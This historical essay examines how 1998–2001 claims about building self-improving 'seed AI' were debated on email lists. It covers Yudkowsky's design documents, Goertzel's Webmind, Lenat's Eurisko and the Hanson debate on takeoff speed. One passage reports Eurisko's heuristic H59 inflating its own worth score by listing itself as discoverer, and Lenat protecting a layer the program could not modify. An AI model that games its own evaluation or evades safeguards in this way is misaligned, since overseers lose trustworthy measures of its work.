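# How Claims of Imminent Self-Improving AI Were Judged, 1998–2001

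## What was claimed, and by whom?

In the late 1990s, most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers worked on one kind of task at a time, such as chess or speech recognition. Between 1998 and 2001, a few people on the edge of the field said that a small team could write a program with general intelligence within years. Some added that the program would then redesign itself until it was more intelligent than any human. They made these claims mostly on email lists and web pages. List members, rival developers, academic researchers and investors had to decide how seriously to take them.

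The most prolific of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen in September 1998. Ben Goertzel, who had written several academic books on the mind, ran a start-up called Webmind. Peter Voss worked independently on the theory of general intelligence.

*Narrow AI* means a program that does one kind of task. *General AI* means a program able to learn and reason across most subjects, as people do. Around 2000, people trying to build general AI often called it "real AI". The label "AGI" became common later. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it for a collection of papers, *Artificial General Intelligence*, where they contrasted it with narrow AI.

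A *seed AI* is a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code, so that each improvement helps it make the next. Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term in *Re: AI*, a message to the Extropians email list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to pass beyond human limits. The program would keep redesigning itself to be more intelligent until it ran out of hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology. *Recursive self-improvement* is the general name for a process in which gains in ability raise the ability to make further gains. Yudkowsky called the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence *the Singularity*.

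### Yudkowsky's documents

Yudkowsky published the first draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a seed AI, in September 1998. In his announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the draft as about half complete at 210 kilobytes, but gave no date, team or budget. He thanked the extropian philosopher Max More for provoking it. More had challenged the assertion that an AI of human intelligence implies one beyond human intelligence, so the draft began as an argument about what happens after general AI exists.

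Yudkowsky proposed to build the mind from modules, which he called domdules, each dealing with one domain. Yudkowsky (2000) later wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that a module needed data structures that mirror the things in its domain, and small pieces of code that notice simple facts about them. It also had to connect those facts with the program's goals and with other modules, and to start from a goal and invent a design that met it. The most important module was the "codic cortex", which would perceive and handle program code as the brain's visual cortex handles images. Humans have no such organ, and Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter. In the early versions, programmers would write much of this machinery by hand.

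Yudkowsky cited Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, as his precedent. By his account, it had done things no human had done in fields from game-playing to circuit design, and he considered it the best existing example of a seed AI. He also noted that its source code was not available, so his readers could not run the program and had to rely on Lenat's papers.

The urgency came from nanotechnology, the projected ability to build machines atom by atom. In a December exchange with list member Billy Brown, Yudkowsky (1998) said his main reason for building a seed AI was to beat the nanotechnologists. He had still not begun by the following summer. When another member, Emlyn O'Regan, asked about his progress, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that he needed a vast pool of networked hardware, open-source volunteers and a willing community of programmers. Meanwhile, he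 was designing a computer language for them to use.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky released *The Plan to Singularity*. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that the target date was 2010. He based that date on the danger rather than the difficulty of the work. He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 and that nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, in each case assuming that the world continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies came first. He expected a catastrophic war to follow nanotechnology, so he thought an AI project had to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He stated plainly that the target was not the most likely date.

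Yudkowsky also did not think that one team could meet it, writing that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He proposed to start an industry instead. Volunteers would write Flare, a programming language, and Aicore, a free toolkit of AI modules. Companies would adopt the toolkit because it made software cheaper to write, and their improvements would develop it towards a seed AI. He wanted to begin with two developers and about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for three years. He added that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity. Neither Flare nor Aicore existed. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare, admitted to "aggravated vaporware", and called the first version of Aicore simply an idea.

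His tone was bolder by 18 May. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, introduced a rewritten design with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He said in the same message that what he had published was only the beginning. He reported no program or experiment. The theory consisted of 180 kilobytes of design argument. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he rushed it out in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit.

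On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The next spring, in a notice on the Foresight website titled *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described its purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that becomes the first AI beyond human level. By then he had marked much of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. In a note at its head he replaced the open-source industry with a private research team, which would take a seed AI through three stages. He explained that better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought, and that the older plan would still serve if the problem proved harder. In January 2000 he had thought no single project could build a mind, but by September a change in theory alone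 had led him to think a private team perhaps could.

Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, quoted Yudkowsky's statement that he had also moved the expected date of the Singularity, from 2025 to 2008. Yudkowsky's main reason was that he no longer pictured the whole human race pooling its computers, and had worked out how to build the seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers wired together. Yudkowsky (2001) was soon defending this reason in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*. Samantha Atkins, a list member who was not one of the Institute's founders, asked in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001) where she could find the write-up and the plans for the project, money and staff. Yudkowsky's answer, preserved in Atkins's follow-up of 19 January 2001, was that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down, obtained funding, hired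 engineers or started work, all of which took time. In another message in the thread, he advised a reader to go on expecting to pay off his mortgage, because his range of dates still ran to 2020.

By the summer of 2001 the Institute's design document was *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and in July the Institute formally launched Flare as a project under Dmitriy Myshkin. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the steps towards the AI itself. Programmers would first get the parts working in isolation, then make them all work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. They would choose this thought in advance and debug until the general machinery produced it. After that the program had to form symbols such as "three" and "number", and to string thoughts together unaided. Yudkowsky guessed that it could learn tic-tac-toe once it had passed a fair part of this list.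 He grouped the whole path into three undated stages: reaching general intelligence, using that intelligence to rewrite the program down to machine code, and raising its skills to human level.

### Goertzel and Voss

Goertzel and a group of friends founded Webmind Inc. in 1997, and at its peak 50 scientists and engineers on four continents worked on its AI Engine. The company collapsed in late March 2001, when the market for technology start-ups fell. A core group kept working and looking for money, and weeks later *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) set out what they expected to achieve.

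With funding, they would complete a first version within 18 to 24 months. It would know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, though Goertzel expected it to be a good deal stupider than people overall. Within about two more years, it should be able to rewrite its own source code. Counting from April 2001, the first version would be finished between late 2002 and spring 2003, and the self-rewriting program around 2005.

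Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, which for this program meant the internet. Modules for reasoning, learning and language would share one network of nodes and links, and he expected a mind to emerge from their interaction. The estimate depends heavily on that expectation. His team had written a large amount of the code and had tested and tuned modules separately, but had not completed the whole system. Goertzel said he was somewhat worried that the system had too many parameters to tune, and slightly more worried that the computers of the day were too weak for it.

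In April 2001 Goertzel described Voss as a freelance AI theorist and cryonics pioneer whose ideas he liked very much. He borrowed Voss's explanation of why nobody had yet built general AI. According to Voss, 80% of people in the field did not want to work on general intelligence. Of those who did, journals and funders pushed 80% towards other work. Of those who persisted, 80% started from wrong premises, and nearly all the rest lacked resources. These percentages leave 0.8% of the field working on general intelligence from the right premises, before accounting for the lack of resources. They are round numbers and did not come from a survey. They gave builders a reason to discount experts' indifference, since on this view most experts had never tried to build general AI. Goertzel mentioned no company, staff or deadline in connection with Voss, and left him out of a survey of at least six rival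 projects.

| Claim | Team | Resources | Deadline | Working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, announcing *Coding a Transhuman AI*, September 1998 | Not stated | Not stated | Never stated | None reported |
| Yudkowsky, announcing *The Plan to Singularity*, January 2000 | Two developers to start, then an industry | About $100,000 to start; $300,000 for three years | "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010" | None |
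| Yudkowsky, announcing version 2.0a, May 2000 | Not stated | Not stated | Never stated | None reported |
| Yudkowsky, after founding the Institute, January 2001 | A private research team, still to be hired | A Beowulf network | Singularity "moved from 2025 to 2008" | None claimed |
| Yudkowsky, on *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, August 2001 | Not stated | Flare, a language still in development | Never stated | No AI code reported |
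| Goertzel, April 2001 | 50 at its peak, then a core group | Company closed; seeking funds | "within 18-24 months", if funded | Large parts written; whole unfinished |
| Voss, as Goertzel described him, April 2001 | "Freelance" | Not stated | Never stated | Not stated |

These dates are different kinds of claim. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as a target for a project that nobody had yet funded. The 2008 date given in January 2001 was a forecast with a wide range. Goertzel's 18 to 24 months was an engineering estimate and the easiest of the three to prove wrong, although the period would begin only once funding arrived. The basis of Yudkowsky's forecasts had also changed. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that in 1996 he calculated a Singularity in 2021 by extrapolating hardware and adding a simple model of machines that improve their own hardware. Five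 years later he based the date on confidence in his own design, which outsiders had no comparable way to check.

### Nearness, team size and self-improvement

Critics often treated three claims as one: that general AI was near, that a small team could build it, and that it would then improve itself quickly. Any one could be true without the others. For example, a worldwide industry might build general AI within ten years but find that it improved no faster than other software. In January 2000, Yudkowsky himself held that general AI could come soon and would improve itself, but that no single project could build it.

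Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, later guessed that 80% of the effort in building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for an AI with benevolent goals. By that guess, any builder of general AI would face most of the same work. A critic could therefore answer nearly all of the proposal by showing that general intelligence was far off, but would leave most of it untouched by refuting only self-improvement.

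In Yudkowsky's version, though, the claims also supported one another. He used "hard takeoff" to mean a climb in ability that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the program is well past human intelligence. In *Milestones for GISAI*, he thought it likely that this climb would begin well before the program equalled a human being. A small team would then have to build only the part of a mind that could build the rest, which would be easier and take less time than building a whole one. If self-improvement failed to start early, the team would have to write the rest by hand, a task he had judged too large for any one project.

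Goertzel's schedule did not depend on self-improvement in this way. His team would first create a fairly intelligent program and teach it about programming languages and algorithms. It would practise on simple programs and modify its own code only after it had real engineering experience. Goertzel believed that Yudkowsky wanted to use self-modification earlier, to reach the first intelligent program, and after much thought he had seen no good way to do that. He also expected the takeoff to last a few years, "not minutes". Yudkowsky's definition of a hard takeoff sets no length of time, so two people who both expected one could still differ by years on how long it would take.

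### Who could read and answer

Anyone with an internet connection could read the documents, and any subscriber to the lists could reply in public. On the Extropians list, Brown asked why anyone should build a self-enhancing program when a tool that wrote other programs would be simpler and safer, and Samantha Atkins wanted evidence of a team and a plan. A member posting as mjg223 objected that the brain contains much software and specialised hardware that nobody understood, and asked where the figure of 2020 came from. In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) referred him to the design document, which had grown to 343 kilobytes by then.

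Yudkowsky closed many of his messages with a disclaimer that, unless otherwise specified, he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew. A critic who found a gap in the design therefore could not tell whether the gap was in the theory or only in the part he had published.

Two further lists drew a more committed readership. Yudkowsky started the Singularitarian list in March 1999 for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. The SL4 list carried its first message on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate comfortably. Its subscribers already took superhuman AI seriously, and several builders of general AI argued with one another there. Agreement from these subscribers is weak evidence that a claim was sound, but their doubts count for more because they did not object to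 the goal.

The Foresight Institute reached a somewhat wider audience. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986, according to EA Forum's *Foresight Institute*. Its website carried Yudkowsky's notice *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, which offered the paper for review before the Institute's conference, and its spring 2001 gathering included a Singularity interest group. Some of these readers had technical skills and were willing to use them. Another item on the Institute's site reports that Aaron Davidson and David Gobel formed Vastmind, a distributed-computing company, after discussions on the Extropians and Singularitarian lists.

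University researchers could have read all of this too, but Yudkowsky made little effort to bring it to them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that he was more likely to find the talent he needed in cognitive science or programming than in academic AI, which he thought was crippled by the ideologies of its early decades. He added that it might be worth letting academic AI know what was going on, but he was not sure it would be worth the controversy.

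## Could a program improve itself before it was intelligent?

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to begin rewriting its own code well before it was as intelligent as a human, and a small team's chances of success depended on that early start. His critics thought that a program had to understand what a piece of code was for before it could improve that code in any deep way, and that a program with this understanding would already be intelligent.

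### Finney's watchmakers

Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, raised the objection on 20 May 2000, two days after Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of his design. In *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Finney (2000) wrote that he had never understood the codic cortex, the design's module for perceiving program code. It reminded him of the "watchmakers" in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's science-fiction novels, animals that evolved inside an industrial civilisation and handle machinery by instinct. On a human ship, they rebuild a coffee maker to make the best coffee imaginable, although they have never come across coffee. They also alter the ship's force field, which normally absorbs energy until it overloads and explodes, so that it expands and radiates the energy away.

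Finney thought such animals were impossible, because machines work by complex logic and anyone who wants to improve one must first understand what it does. An animal could not know what would make coffee taste better, or that an expanding shield would protect a ship for longer. He thought the codic cortex had the same limitation, because it was a fragment of a mind and not intelligent in itself. It could parse code and make strictly local improvements, but existing software already did that. Anything more required "a deep understanding of the purpose of code". He asked whether the codic cortex was meant to be more than an optimising compiler and, if so, what it would do and how. An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster without changing the results, but it has no information about whether those results are worth having.

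Michael Wiik, another list member, objected the next day that the watchmakers could make tiny adjustments to the coffee maker and watch how the humans responded. They would not need to know what coffee is for if they had a signal that improved when the coffee did. Natural selection works in much this way, so Finney's premise that understanding must come first is too strong. To improve something, a program needs either to understand its purpose or to have a test that can stand in for that understanding. Wiik's watchmakers got their test from the people around them, but a program rewriting its own mind has no obvious equivalent.

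### Fabulich's subgoals and the charge of circularity

Dan Fabulich had replied within hours of Finney's message. He agreed that an unintelligent fragment could do only part of the work and that the rest of the mind would have to give it something to do. But he rejected the comparison with coffee, because the program would have a detailed description of what to maximise rather than the bare goal "enhance intelligence". He expected programmers to write much of that description by hand.

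Fabulich then quoted the design document's answer to a related objection, that defining intelligence as the ability to increase intelligence is circular and gives a program nothing definite to aim at. Yudkowsky denied that he defined intelligence this way, and wrote that even if he had, a test such as chess-playing ability would break the circle. His main argument was that the human brain has more than a hundred distinct areas, whose individual tasks differ in kind from the intelligence they produce together. A program could likewise treat one module as an isolated process and improve that module's performance at a clearly defined task. These gains would "eventually sum up to improved overall intelligence".

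This answers the charge of circularity, because a module that finds edges in an image can get better at finding them without anyone having to define intelligence. It only partly answers Finney. The gains may not add up, since a module can score higher on its own measure while becoming less useful to the others. An edge-finder might become faster by ignoring faint edges that another module needs, and only a test of the whole mind would show the loss. The passage also starts from an overall intelligence that can examine its own modules, and Finney doubted that the program could have this ability at that stage. Fabulich answered that programmers would write it. He acknowledged what this implied, sometimes wondering whether Yudkowsky was claiming only that the step from a hand-written AI to a superhuman one would be easy, and he added that even this could be strongly doubted.

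### Three accounts of the codic cortex

Finney restated his question the same afternoon without mentioning the watchmakers. He asked exactly what the codic cortex would do, how powerful it would be, and how intelligent. He said the document was not very clear on these points, and over the next four days three people gave him three different accounts.

Fabulich said this part of the AI would write code in Flare, Yudkowsky's planned programming language, to specifications supplied by the rest of the AI. He compared this to the way the brain turns a thought into a grammatical sentence, and said it was the job people pay programmers to do. Matt Gingell, who also posted as mjg223, replied that it sounded more like the job programmers write compilers to do. A compiler already takes a specification in a rigorous language, such as C, and produces the finished program. The hard part is working out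 what the program should do and stating it exactly, which Fabulich had left to the rest of the AI.

Billy Brown, who had earlier asked why anyone should build a self-enhancing program at all, thought that none of the answers so far had been very informative. He began with an AI that writes code as a human does, by conscious thought at every step, and described what could replace its methods one at a time:

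- a dedicated system for modelling software components, in place of a visual system meant for physical objects;
- a converter from machine code into a form the AI could reason about;
- a library of code generators for common tasks, which the AI could extend;
- a complete record of how its development tools behave, and a short-term memory that holds more than the five to seven items a person can manage;
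- an evolutionary system for breeding software components, ideally with an automatic way of turning a specification into a "fitness function", the score that decides which variants survive.

By the end, the AI would be writing machine code several orders of magnitude faster than it had at the start. Brown acknowledged that this would take a huge amount of work, but each addition would help a little by itself. His list goes well beyond an optimising compiler, which answers that part of Finney's question. But it starts with "a very human-like AI". Brown explained how an intelligent program could become a much better programmer, but Finney's doubt was about a program that was not yet intelligent. The automatic fitness function also depends on solving Finney's problem, because it has to turn a purpose into a score.

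Yudkowsky (2000) gave his own account on 24 May in *What is a codic cortex?*, writing that the module "doesn't write code. It sees code." A person reading a tic-tac-toe program goes through it line by line and reasons towards a conclusion about what the whole does. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how the lines correspond to the conclusion. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, together with features at several levels. A low-level feature might be a line that uses a memory address without checking that the address is valid, and a very high-level one might be modularity. To build up this perception, the AI could run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and form a picture of what the line does. It would need this perception before it could form the concept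 of tic-tac-toe, and it would need the concept before it could imagine code to fit it.

Yudkowsky said that an optimising compiler was not a codic cortex. He had now told Finney what the module would do and suggested a way to begin building it. But he also wrote that a sensory modality by itself is "helpless", and so conceded Finney's main point. Knowledge of what code is for would have to come from the higher layers of the mind, where concepts form, and those layers were the unsolved part of general intelligence.

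On the same day, Gingell replied to Fabulich, who had described a system in which each module helps to improve the others once programmers have made the system rich enough. Gingell asked, "How does the machine decide what's an improvement?" He wanted to know how it would pick out real improvements from all the possible changes to itself, and whether it could do so without outside feedback.

### What a test can and cannot supply

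Suppose a program contains a routine for sorting lists. It can generate a variant of the routine and run both versions on a thousand lists. For each list, it checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and records the time taken. If the variant passes every check and runs faster, the program keeps it. The program doesn't need to understand itself or why anyone wants a sorted list, because a programmer has already defined "better".

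Suppose the program also has a routine that forms concepts by grouping its experiences under headings such as "number" or "tool", and the program generates a variant of the routine that groups them differently. Running time doesn't show which grouping is better, since a fast routine may produce useless concepts. The program could count how often its concepts help to solve problems, but somebody has to choose the problems. If programmers choose them, they have decided what counts as better, and a variant that does well on those problems may do badly on others.

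In principle, a program could still improve itself without understanding. Evolution produced human intelligence with no test except survival and reproduction, though it needed a very long time and a whole planet. A team that wanted to finish within a decade needed tests that were quick to run and broad enough to reward general ability. Yudkowsky suggested chess, but a program that judged its own changes by its chess results could become good at chess without gaining general ability. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, played extremely well, yet Yudkowsky himself used it in his message of 24 May as an example of a system that "doesn't notice what it sees".

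### Burkhead and Windows 2000

A year earlier, Lyle Burkhead had approached the problem as an engineering question on a website called Geniebusters. He asked what it would take to write a program that serves as a coder, how complex the job would be compared with writing Windows 2000, the operating system Microsoft was then developing, and whether anyone was working on such a program.

Yudkowsky answered on 8 April 1999, after skimming two chapters of the site, and referred Burkhead to *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He thought a comparison with human coding ability missed the point because code would be a native domain for an AI. The AI would write most code almost by reflex and need conscious thought for only a tiny fraction. He expected even a "coder drone", unable to act as architect or foreman, to outprogram the whole human race. He also believed coding might be so general a task that the drone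 would rapidly improve itself to a superhuman level.

Yudkowsky described what a finished coder could do, but he did not say how large a job it would be to write one. He did not compare the work with Windows 2000 or name a project that had started. His last suggestion strengthens Burkhead's case. If coding is general enough to lead to a superhuman mind, writing the coder is probably about as hard as writing a general AI. AI systems now write code, but Burkhead was asking how much work it would take to build one by hand.

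Speed alone may also matter less than Yudkowsky supposed. A later post, Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, opens with the story of a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines of code a day until he learned about loops. A loop repeats an instruction as often as necessary, so a few lines can replace thousands.

### What Eurisko did

Yudkowsky did have one working precedent, Eurisko. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built it to overcome the limits of his earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function. AM progressed from sets to numbers, then to multiplication, then to divisors and primes.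 After about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM started defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and that the program needed a way to develop new ones.

Lenat designed Eurisko to store each heuristic as a record with labelled slots, the same form used for every other concept, so that heuristics could work on one another. His 1983 paper on the program, *EURISKO*, describes one case. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything that had succeeded that often. A third found that H12's test for possible relevance joined its conditions with AND, and changed the AND to OR. The new version passed this test much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several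 rules that would have prevented the mistake. After tracking how these rules performed, it permanently kept one that forbade replacing AND with OR in that kind of slot.

Eurisko could do this because it recorded how often each rule applied, how much time it took and what resulted. It also scored each concept's worth, up to about 1,000. This score was its answer to the question Gingell would later ask, but it was easy to corrupt. One of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues, not the program, eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, and that the score had therefore stopped measuring anything useful. Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he set aside a small layer that the rest of the system could not modify.

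Eurisko's work on its own code closely resembles the sorting example. The program was written in Lisp, a programming language that has a quick, narrow test of equality called EQ and a broader one called EQUAL. Lenat reported that Eurisko conjectured from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, and one of its heuristics led it to try the quick test first. To his surprise, this made EQUAL faster, because that version of Lisp had a small bug. Eurisko then swapped the two tests in parts of its own code. Most of the changes were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements.

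Lenat had hoped for deeper changes too. He stored Eurisko's control procedure, which chose and carried out its tasks, in a form the program could edit. The program's edits "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Eurisko sometimes succeeded with small changes it could measure but failed with deep changes to a procedure it did not understand, which is close to what Finney's argument predicts.

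### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous through Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player in the game's national tournament designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated battles and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers. According to Johnson, it simulated some 10,000 battles. Lenat put the computing time at 1,300 hours.

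Most entrants in 1981 brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent sank fifty and lost nineteen of its twenty. Lenat, who had never played the game before, won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Some of what Eurisko had learned carried over, including a general rule to prefer designs that are nearly extreme. Johnson reported that the organisers then told Lenat they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

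Lenat did much of the work himself. After about every twelve hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suspected that even 40% was too generous because Lenat was promoting his software. The contributor was guessing at Lenat's motives and admitted to knowing nothing about the tournament game. But even on Lenat's own figures, a person was regularly making judgements that a seed AI would have to make for itself.

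The game also suited the program unusually well. A simulated battle produces a clear winner within half an hour, so Eurisko had the kind of test that a concept-forming routine lacks. Lenat's conditions for automated discovery included a way to run or simulate experiments, but he warned that a program cannot get beyond the knowledge built into its simulator. He described Eurisko's discoveries as loopholes in the rules, with little application to real ships. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

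Eurisko's results in mathematics were weaker. After about 500 hours, it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

### Why it stalled

Lenat blamed the way he had represented heuristics. AM had done well because mathematical ideas are short when written in Lisp, and a small change to a short expression often yields another meaningful idea. Many heuristics ran to more than a page of code, and small changes usually ruined them. Over six years, Lenat and his colleagues divided these long rules among more and more specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from sixty lines to three. The success rate then recovered. Eurisko eventually proposed some new slots itself, but the idea behind the redesign came from people. In *Why AM and Eurisko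 Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown acknowledged that learning new heuristics had turned out to be much harder than they first realised.

Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly rebuilt both programs and identified another obstacle. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that a discovery program must be able to use its own discoveries to make further ones. AM had reached numbers through a rule that recognised only a few simple ways of altering lists. The "numbers" it produced lacked that structure, so the rule could not work on them, and AM used it only once. A self-improving program has to meet the same condition in every round, or it stops after its first success. How fast it would improve if it did was a separate dispute.

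Other academics complained that nobody really knew why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found its techniques obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called it a methodological failure because researchers had not followed it up to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase was more sympathetic and thought Lenat's efforts to explain AM's problems were unusual in a field that tended to drop projects after a brief success.

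Eurisko's failure does not show that a better-equipped program, such as the one Yudkowsky proposed, would also fail. Lenat had blamed the failed edits partly on Eurisko's poor understanding of programming, which Yudkowsky's codic cortex was meant to correct. But the codic cortex existed only as a design, and Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

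## Would progress come from a few large insights or many small ones?

A program that could rewrite itself would still have to keep finding improvements, and how fast it progressed would depend on how large they were and how soon they ran out. Robin Hanson, an economist then on a health-policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, pressed Yudkowsky on this point in September 1998. Yudkowsky was still adding sections to the first draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI* at the time.

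They met in a debate that Hanson organised about the ideas of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the world might then change completely within months or even days. According to Hanson (1998), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Vinge, the invited commentators and anyone else interested debated this on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson had also invited the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprinted comments by eight people, but none by these four.

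### Hanson's objection

Max More, whose earlier challenge had prompted Yudkowsky's design, wrote in his comment that he had no doubt about human-level AI but doubted that drastically superintelligent minds would follow immediately. Yudkowsky argued in reply that, on fixed hardware, a more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, which frees computing power that it can use to become more intelligent still. He called the point at which each gain is large enough to bring about the next the "Transcend Point". He thought we could learn nothing about this process from the human brain, because people do not redesign their own brains.

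On 8 September Hanson asked where Yudkowsky got his conclusions from, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. People had been improving themselves for a long time. By a six-year-old's definition, under which a smart person is one who knows and can do many things, we are vastly more intelligent than our ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson drew three lessons from this history:

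- People try the easiest big improvements before the others, which counteracts the advantage that smarter people have in making any one improvement.
- Growth is social, because a whole world economy improves together and no single creature improves itself.
- Big, easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from the accumulation of many small ones.

He added that attempts to write AI programs had taught similar lessons, and asked why an isolated seed AI would then find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements" in its own design.

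His comment on Vinge gave some examples. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen at a steady rate for a century. Computers had made chip designers much more capable for decades, yet progress in chips had not sped up, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

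The chip example is the closest to a seed AI, since better chips help engineers design the next ones. The point about the economy counts most against a small team, because an economy gets its improvements from millions of people working on different problems, while an isolated program would have to find all of its own.

Yudkowsky replied within about an hour that he was reasoning from his own design and his understanding of how and why it would work. He rejected analogy on the grounds that nature contains no intelligence that enhances itself. He described evolution's improvement of humans as "A" being optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI would be "C" optimised by "C". He expected its progress to alternate between sudden jumps and long halts, depending on whether a gain in intelligence brought enough efficiency to sustain the process. He thought slow improvement would come only from human intervention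 or extra hardware. He wasn't certain of any of this, and expected a long period of adding computers and adjusting code before the big jump.

### Five breakthroughs and one short page

Yudkowsky also disputed Hanson's account of AI. He saw the field's history as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five wins and, two days later, summarized each in a sentence.

| Breakthrough | What it was | The insight, as Yudkowsky summarised it |
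|---|---|---|
| HEARSAY II | A program of the 1970s for understanding speech, in which separate modules posted their guesses in a shared workspace | Use many small procedures that respond to shared data and change it, instead of a hierarchy |
| Marr's vision theory | David Marr's account of how vision builds from the edges in an image to a sketch of visible surfaces and their depth | Extract simple features from the image, then extract complex features from the simple ones |
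| Neural nets | Networks of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections | Capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly |
| Copycat | Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell's program for solving analogies between strings of letters | Build an analogy from smaller bonds and groups, which the most abstract features hold together |
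| Eurisko | Lenat's discovery program, which applied its rules of thumb to one another | Heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, and improve themselves |

Yudkowsky wrote these summaries in answer to a test Hanson had set. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone should be able to write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was very far from true, he concluded that the field depended on many little insights, which people needed years of reading and experience to gather.

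The five summaries come to about a hundred words. Nobody could write Copycat after reading them, as Hanson would have predicted. Yudkowsky replied that general relativity also fits into two sentences: gravity is a curvature of space-time and not a force, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. He thought this was one big, very complex insight, even though people need years to understand it. He acknowledged that science as a whole contains many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones.

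His reply weakens the test, because how long an idea takes to learn does not show how many ideas it contains. But the reply doesn't add much to the case that a seed AI would improve quickly. Even if general relativity is a single insight, physicists needed a lot of earlier mathematics and physics to reach it. A program seeking an insight that large might also need years of smaller work first, and its progress would then be slow for the reason Hanson gave.

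The list is also weak evidence. Yudkowsky picked the five systems himself and had no measure of how much each had contributed. Human researchers had found them over several decades, and by his own account most other attempts had failed. If large advances are that rare, a program that depends on them will spend most of its time stuck. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, since he expected long halts, but he still had to explain why the advances would come one after another once the program passed a certain point.

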